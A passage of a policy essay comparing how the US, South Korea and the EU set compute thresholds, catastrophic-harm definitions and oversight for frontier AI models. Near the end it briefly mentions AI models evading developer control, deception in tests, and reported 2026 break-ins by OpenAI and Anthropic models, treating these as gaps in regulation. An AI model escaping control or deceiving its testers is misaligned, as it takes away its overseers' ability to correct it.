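Trump's own order on frontier models reportedly contains no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. In early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, his administration considered requiring government clearance before companies could release certain models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review. The order Trump signed about a month later instead set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

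An agency that can test models can identify a dangerous one even if it was trained with little compute. But a developer cannot know before training whether the agency will select its model, and outsiders cannot check the selection unless the agency publishes its criteria. An appointed intelligence official makes this decision, which matters less while the reviews are voluntary but would matter a great deal if a later order made them compulsory. A president can also withdraw this order as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

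### Blocking state laws by executive order

Congress declined to block state AI laws in 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House bill that September, listed in Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), proposed a temporary moratorium alongside a federal plan for AI, but it never left committee. An attempt to block state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

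On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued the same aim without a vote in Congress. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the National Law Review reported that the department had not finished its evaluation.

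Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports his objections to each federal move, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. He is right about the executive order itself, because it directs federal officials. A state law stays in force unless a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

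Pressure can work without a court ruling, however. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the act in court, though legislators had already postponed it once. In Utah, a House committee passed HB 286, a bill with the same thresholds as SB 53, without dissent. Then, on 12 February, a White House office wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in a primary and may reintroduce it in 2027.

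### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It used the states' thresholds for compute and revenue. Developers above both would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build models. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

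The sponsors stressed uniformity and the need for bipartisan support, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China. Two software industry associations also supported the draft.

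The opposition was broader. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, objected to any limit on what states could do to protect workers. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' own AI commission said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so the dispute was more about which level of government should decide than about party.

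### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the package into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the frontier rules on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sorts the developers above it by what they earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

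| Developer | Additional conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also let a licensed private organisation assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

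The spending conditions cover companies that the states' revenue condition does not. Suppose a start-up has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years and earned $60 million. In California it would have only the light duties, but under the FRONTIER Act it would need a safety framework and an audit.

A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Anthropic had asked California to adopt the same one-way power in 2024. The official would have to aim for thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to present that risk, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

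The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that none of the three state laws contains. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the risk existed. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would make the first judgement about danger, which SB 1047 would have left to the developer.

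The threshold would limit this power as well as impose paperwork. The Secretary could use the power only against models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models derived from one already under an order. The Secretary could not use it against a dangerous model trained independently with less compute.

### How far the bill displaces state law

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. This ban has no end date, unlike the freeze in the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the ban's targets. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could also choose to receive the federal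 reports and sue for the federal penalties.

The section might also prevent states from choosing a lower threshold. It protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, however little compute the model took. A state law requiring audits above 10^25 operations could therefore be blocked, even though the federal duties begin only at 10^26. The state could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so the ban does not cover smaller models. If a court rejected this argument, only Congress could extend such duties to models below 10^26.

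### A shutdown bill and a 10^25 draft

A second bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to be able to shut down the systems it covers, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026). The bill is not known to have come to a vote. SB 1047 contained a similar requirement.

In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, criticized a draft bill with a lower threshold. His post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), described an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress that treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The claim of authorship is Sacks's own, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed or denied it.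 Anthropic had accepted a threshold of 10^26 in California, so proposing 10^25 would be a change of position.

Sacks has a point about the number, since many start-ups can raise the roughly $10 million that Clark estimated for 10^25 operations, and computing keeps getting cheaper. But his conclusion depends on what the draft would require of the companies it covers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their heavier duties for companies that earn or spend a great deal, and a bill with a threshold of 10^25 could do the same. An American start-up that offers such a model in Europe already faces the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk at 10^25.

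### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

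The next version may look quite different. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She has not published the full text. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

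The new majorities do not guarantee a law. Under the Senate's current rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could veto a bill that leaves strict state laws in place, since he issued an order meant to remove them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could also start from their own bill, as Axios predicted in June.

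The AI Kill Switch Act will lapse in January too. The draft that Sacks criticised is not known to have been formally introduced.

### Whose voters should decide

The first argument for regulation by Congress is that people across the country bear the risk. A model released in San Francisco could help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, whose voters had no say in California's SB 53. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

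The industry's argument about cost is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His association's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate uses the association's own assumptions and covers every kind of AI law. The three frontier laws put their main duties on very large companies, so replacing them would save small businesses almost nothing.

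Congress can displace state safety rules without writing its own. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass no laws on a subject. A preemption clause must regulate private parties, by giving them duties or rights. Congress could meet this requirement by giving developers a right to build models free of state regulation, so the ruling limits how Congress words a moratorium on state AI laws more than what the moratorium can achieve.

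Whether displacing the states would be democratic depends on what Congress has decided. Congress can reasonably conclude that an industry should be free of certain rules, as it did in 1978 when it deregulated air fares and barred the states from regulating them. Voters who disagree with such a decision know that Congress is responsible for it. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium, however, mostly argued for a pause in state regulation while Congress worked out a national standard. Such a pause takes the decision away from state voters before Congress has made one, and leaves it to the companies in the meantime. Executive Order 14365 has even less democratic support, because the president issued it five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium almost unanimously.

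Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act as introduced would be much easier to justify, since the Act includes duties, audits and an emergency power. Its weakness is that Section 9 would block state laws even if Congress never returned to the subject, which is a real possibility because Congress has debated AI for years without enacting a standard for frontier models. The three-year limit in the June draft would have forced Congress to vote again, although Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI".

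Trahan's new outline would avoid that problem but make the rules somewhat less uniform. A large state could still set stricter terms that companies follow nationwide. Unless Congress defined "more protective", courts would probably have to decide which state laws qualify. For example, a state law that began at 10^25 operations but required no audits would cover more models than the federal law but require less of each developer. The benefit is that a state could try a lower threshold or add a capability test, and Congress could see the results before changing the national threshold.

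## South Korea: a statute that leaves the number to a decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Article 32 places safety duties on companies whose AI systems took more than a certain amount of computation to train, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The ministry that drafted the decree had chosen a threshold of 10^26 operations.

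### What the Assembly decided

Under Article 32, a company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* explains that the aim is to prevent serious harm if a very advanced system escapes human control. The Assembly set these duties and chose training compute as the criterion for who has them.

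The Act did not ban any kind of AI. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital committee of a Korean association of progressive lawyers, told the same newspaper that the Act should ban some kinds, as the EU does, and protect the rights of people affected by AI systems.

The Assembly was much more specific about "high-impact AI", a second class of systems defined by use instead of compute. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act itself lists ten fields, including drinking water, nuclear safety, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. A decree can add others. A hospital can therefore learn from the statute that the law may cover its software, but the developer of a very large model has to look up the decree to find the compute threshold.

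The Act leaves other figures to the decree too, such as the revenue and number of users at which a foreign AI company must appoint a representative in Korea. But legislators could not know who would choose the compute threshold. Yoo Sang-im was science minister when the Assembly voted, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). His successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, published the draft decree under a new president.

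### How the ministry arrived at 10^26

The ministry released its first draft on 8 September 2025, after more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, academics, civil society and other ministries, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). The draft already contained the 10^26 figure.

The Ministry of Science and ICT gave its reasons in November, in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had considered advances in AI technology and regulation abroad, and it cited the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's SB 53. It did not explain why it preferred California's number, but the press release says the decree as a whole put promoting the industry ahead of regulating it and kept requirements to the minimum necessary.

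The American precedent was also weaker than it looked, because no American law with that threshold was in force on 8 September. Biden's order had been revoked, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until three weeks later. The ministry had picked a number that American politicians kept proposing, and by November it could cite a statute.

The figure is a total number of operations, as in the other laws. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes it as 10^26 operations per second, a rate that would take about 320 billion of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed.

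Anyone could comment on the draft decree between 12 November and 22 December. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, had already written to the ministry in October, and it sent its comments on the draft, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025), on the last day. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the government then said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

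The consultation led the ministry to tighten its rules on labelling AI output, but the threshold of 10^26 did not change. The ministry had planned to allow labels that only machines can read, but after objections that people would not recognise deepfakes, it required at least one visible or audible notice. Even so, Koreans could read the proposed threshold for more than four months before it became law, whereas Europeans learned of theirs from a leak during the final negotiations.

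### Two more conditions

Article 32 mentions only compute. The decree adds that the system must also meet criteria that the minister announces, based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. On the eve of the law's entry into force, the ministry summarised the result as three conditions, which ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) reports:

- the system took at least 10^26 operations to train
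- it uses the most advanced technology
- it may affect people's fundamental rights widely and seriously

A system must meet all three conditions. The draft text that Chambers quotes joins them with "and", and the ministry described the final rule in the same way. The minister can therefore exempt a system above 10^26 but cannot add one below it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reads the drafts differently, as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated" as high-risk. That reading would give the minister a power like the European Commission's to designate smaller models.

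This answers part of the usual objection to compute thresholds, since a huge but harmless model can escape the duties. Companies were still unhappy. In ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), one industry representative said that a system above 10^26 is not necessarily dangerous, and another said that nobody knew how the government would judge risk. The ministry replied that the compute figure was one means of judgement, not an absolute standard. Both complaints are fair, but addressing the first makes the second worse. The more weight officials give to risk, the harder it is for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply, and that predictability was the main advantage of counting compute.

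*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, had called compute thresholds one of the Act's "blunt obligations" and argued for oversight based on performance. The additional conditions make the Korean threshold less blunt, but only by covering fewer systems.

### A duty that applied to nobody

Two days before the law took effect, the ministry told reporters that no AI system in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, called the safety duty a precaution for the arrival of far more powerful systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

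The claim is doubtful if it refers to compute alone. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies fall under California's law, which uses the same compute threshold but also covers developers that only intend to train a model that reaches it. The claim is more plausible if it refers to all three conditions, but it is then harder to check because the ministry decides what counts as the most advanced technology and as a serious risk.

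The penalties are light as well. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,300 dollars, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). California's maximum is about fifty times as high.

The Assembly set that maximum, but for at least a year from 22 January 2026, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Officials said the government might extend this grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The Act had already given companies a year after its promulgation to prepare before it took effect, so the executive at least doubled the delay that the legislature had chosen.

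### Changing the figure

The ministry can change the decree quickly. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes an amendment that the ministry published on 21 May 2026 and that was to take effect on 21 July. Among other things, the amendment added farmers and job-seekers to the groups whose access to AI the state must support, but it did not concern compute. A new compute threshold could presumably follow the same timetable, with the ministry publishing a draft, taking comments and sending the text to the president. The criteria on technology and risk can change even faster, since the minister sets them by notice.

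Companies find these layers tiring. One told ZDNet Korea that it had to study the decree, the notices and the guidelines to work out which rules applied to it.

No known amendment has changed the 10^26 threshold. The ministry is now revising its guidelines on high-impact AI instead and aims to finish in January 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026).

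The Assembly has no veto over the decree, unlike the European Parliament, which can block a change to the 10^25 threshold. Under the National Assembly Act, members can review a decree and tell the government that it departs from the statute, but the government decides how to respond. The Assembly's real power is to amend the AI Basic Act, for example by writing in its own threshold.

The National Assembly had an early opportunity to set the threshold itself when it passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, almost four months after the ministry made its figure public. It left the choice to the ministry. Shin & Kim's account of the amendment covers the president's AI council, support for specialists, and the use of AI by public bodies.

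Lawmakers have since shown more interest in dangerous models. In August 2026 Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. An Se-jun (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that they argued the existing law had inadequate safeguards for such models. The bill was one of nine to amend the Act in about six weeks, and it is not known to have come to a vote.

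Members can also question the minister. At the Assembly's annual audit of the ministry on 23 October, they questioned Bae all day about a state-backed project to build a Korean frontier model (Lee 2026, *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). They asked who had decided on the project, when, and whether it would favour particular companies. None of the reported questions was about the compute threshold.

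They had a reason to ask about it, because the project could produce the first Korean system above 10^26. Bae told them that the model would have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters. If all 2 trillion were active for every token, the 6ND formula gives

10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens,

or about half as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. If only a tenth of the parameters were active, the model would need about 83 trillion tokens. The ministry that promotes this project also drafts the threshold and applies the other two conditions. In September Bae had written that Korea "cannot afford" to slow down AI development, though he wanted safety to advance alongside it, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026).

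### Who made the choice

There is a good case that the Assembly kept the important decision for itself. It decided that the makers of the largest systems owe the public certain precautions, and it left specialists to set a number that would probably need regular adjustment. The decree came from a nationally elected president and a ministry that answers the Assembly's questions. The ministry consulted openly and can replace the number in about two months, which no American state can do. Kim Kyeong-man compared the Act to a bus that sets off with its doors still open, and said it passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect.

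The opposite view is that a safety duty means little until someone decides whom it applies to. Article 32 does not specify whether the threshold should cover the best models on the market, only future ones, or any that could cause a catastrophe. Because the Assembly did not state such an aim, the ministry had to choose one itself, in addition to the technical task of finding a number that fits it.

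The Korean record mostly supports this second view, because the executive decided that the duty the Assembly had voted for would apply to nobody for the time being. The ministry had two foreign thresholds to choose from, 10^25 and 10^26. At 10^25, Llama 3.1 and other models already in use would have met the compute condition. The ministry chose 10^26, added two conditions that the Act does not mention, and then announced that the duty applied to no system in the world.

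That may have been a sensible decision for a country trying to catch up with American and Chinese developers, and many legislators may have agreed with it. The Act passed with support from both main parties, and most of its provisions promote the industry. But the Assembly never voted on whether the duty should cover existing models or only future ones. Members were interested enough in AI to have introduced 477 bills on it by 19 October 2026, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. They could have told the ministry to cover the most capable models in public use and left it to work out the number of operations, which would not have required them to understand training runs in detail.

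## What the laws fix and what they leave to developers

South Korea's Assembly created a safety duty and let a ministry decide whom it covered, while the European and American legislatures decided this themselves. But a legislature that wants to control dangerous AI also has to decide what harm to prevent, how much risk of it to accept, and what to forbid outright.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
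|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, unless they rebut the presumption, and of models the Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Companies with a system of at least 10^26 operations that also meets the ministry's two other conditions |
| What counts as large-scale harm | Significant effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No figure |
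| What risk is acceptable | Each developer sets its own criteria, under the AI Office's supervision | Each large developer decides in its own framework | Each company assesses its own risks and reports to the ministry |
| What the law forbids | A list of practices, whatever the size of the model | No capability or outcome | No kind of AI |

It is hard to tell which companies even the first row covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one. The three largest models all date from 2025, so the list probably omits newer ones whose developers have published too little for an estimate. CSIS concludes that in practice California's law would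 cover only xAI and OpenAI, while Brookings had estimated five to eight companies.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model's development, storage, use or deployment will materially contribute to either of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

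- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in share value and harm from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military operation that killed hundreds of people with a frontier model's help. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, shows that New York's amended law uses the same figures. Illinois's law uses them too.

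In July 2025 SB 53 still set the figure at 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended this in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations". That justifies a high number, but it would justify 20 or 500 equally well. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the definition with 50 instead of 100 and does not explain the change there.

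Legislators halved the number but narrowed the rest of the definition at the same time, so the change was less strict than it looks. The July text counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so three linked attacks that each killed 40 people would have made one catastrophe with 120 victims. The final law would count each attack separately, and none would reach the figure. The July text also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. Under the final law, an attack on a power grid that a gang planned with a model's help would probably not count, because people would be directing it.

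The committee had better reasons for the kinds of harm it chose. California's expert group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond that already posed by older technology such as search engines. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but the committee argued that a frontier model can also combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. This is why the list includes weapons but leaves out publicly available information.

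Legislators are entitled to choose 50, as they are to choose a speed limit, although nobody could prove that either number is exactly right. The number's function matters more than its exact value. In SB 53 it determines which dangers a large developer must write about. It does not limit how many deaths the public will accept, because the law attaches no probability to it. The American aviation standard, by contrast, limits both how severe a failure may be and how often it may occur.

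The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It protects more than the American definition does, including people's rights, but it has no casualty figure and gives developers more room to interpret it.

The difference also affects which incidents developers must report. According to CSIS, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to someone's health, rights or property, or to the environment. In California, developers must report a single death only in certain cases, such as when it results from a loss of control of the model or from someone stealing or altering its parameters.

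### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company defines the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, how it tests whether a model has reached them, and what precautions follow from the results. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the tests and precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The law leaves the content to the company, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

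Google's threshold for cyberattacks predates SB 53 but is the kind the law requires. The July analysis quotes it from Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which defines a "critical capability level" as the point at which a model could give significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, cutting their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an earlier warning level, and that revised versions might reach the critical level within months. If Google put this threshold in its framework, it would have to follow whatever precautions it had attached to the threshold. But SB 53 would also allow another developer to set its threshold at a hundredfold reduction in cost.

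The committee added capability thresholds to the bill because leading companies already used them and outside experts could test models against them. Such tests work only if the thresholds are precise. The July bill required companies to describe their safety measures "in specific detail", but the final law requires them only to describe how they "approach" each subject.

The final law is also stricter in that it requires a company to comply with its framework as well as publish it. A company that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a "large" developer. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public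 cannot.

This arrangement penalises broken promises rather than dangerous releases. Suppose two companies each build a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The first has promised in its framework never to release such a model without certain safeguards, and the second has promised only to "consider" them. If both release their models without those safeguards, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk by making firm commitments. It can also weaken them later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the 30 days start when the change is made, the public could learn of a weaker rule after the company has begun to use it.

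Legislators removed two provisions that would have revealed more about these decisions. Under the July bill, a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasoning. The bill's author had also agreed that companies should tell the attorney general when a model first crossed some of their own thresholds. The final law requires companies only to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release the model.

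The EU leaves the same judgement to developers but supervises it more closely. A developer that signs the Code of Practice defines its own levels of danger for each kind of risk, called risk tiers, and its own criteria for which levels are acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can question those choices. According to CSIS, the code also requires outside evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry objected that the requirement went further than the Act.

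Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. It can therefore overrule a company's view of acceptable risk, which no California official can do under SB 53. But Parliament and the Council did not set a level of danger at which the Commission must act.

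### What Europe forbids outright

Article 5 of the AI Act bans outright social scoring, systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and building databases of faces collected indiscriminately from the internet. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a developer cannot avoid them by publishing a framework.

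The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added bans on AI systems for generating realistic intimate images of people without their consent or for generating child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, and the bans apply from 2 December, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

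Even counting from the Commission's proposal for the whole omnibus, the ban was signed in less than eight months and began to apply in a little over a year. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

Under the ban, suppliers may not offer a system intended to produce such material, or a general system that lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters, if this output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". Users may not use any system to produce it. Companies may still develop the underlying technical ability, since the ban concerns what they put on the market and how people use it.

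Legislators defined the violation in detail. The preamble lists the body parts that count as intimate, excludes cartoons, allows for medical uses, and specifies that increasing the nudity in an existing intimate picture is a violation but changing its background is not. No European or American law describes in comparable detail how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

The intimate-imagery ban was easier to write because the harm was already visible. "Nudification" apps were widespread, their victims were identifiable, and the preamble describes the images as a form of sexual violence. Other European laws already covered much of the same conduct, so legislators did not have to settle a new moral question. They also did not need a test to predict what an AI system might later be able to do. Someone still has to judge whether a system's safeguards are adequate, but an inspector can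 test them by trying to produce a forbidden image, though the preamble has to make an exception for legitimate testing that involves child abuse material.

A legislature could use the same structure for catastrophic harm by forbidding the release of any model for which expert-level help with a biological weapon is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the safeguards are adequate. The release bans that legislators passed in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act came close to this. Enforcement would be much harder, since an inspector would need specialists to judge whether the model's instructions would work, and nobody could safely test them. A legislature could still define the violation, even though proving it would be very difficult. Legislators also cannot wait for the kind of evidence they had about nudification apps, because with biological weapons it would come only from a catastrophe.

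### Models used only inside the company

Developers use their most advanced models for months before releasing them, and they never release some of them. A law that applies only from release would not cover incidents such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that came to light in the summer of 2026.

SB 53 covers part of this activity. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, storage and use, so an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk under the law. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer also sends the state regular summaries of these risks. The committee supported reporting on internal use because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

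The July bill would have made companies publish these assessments, but the final law exempts even the summaries from public records requests. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or test the model does not count. Californians could therefore get no official information about a dangerous model that a company uses every day but never releases.

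The rules on incidents leave a wider gap. The July version would have required a report of any theft of a frontier model's parameters. The final law requires one only if the theft causes death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a frontier model without the company having to tell the state. California's test for loss of control is much the same narrow one as in New York's amended law. Deception by a model does not count if the developer designed the test to provoke it. Whether the summer's break-ins qualified would depend on how the models got out and what the tests were for.

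The EU's law covers more models and more kinds of harm than California's, but may cover less of what happens before release. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission that a model in training will pass 10^25 operations, but if Huijts is right, it may not have to report incidents during internal tests of the same model, even if the model escapes. The Commission may disagree, and the dispute over the summer's incidents could settle the question.

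### Whether thin evidence justifies the choice

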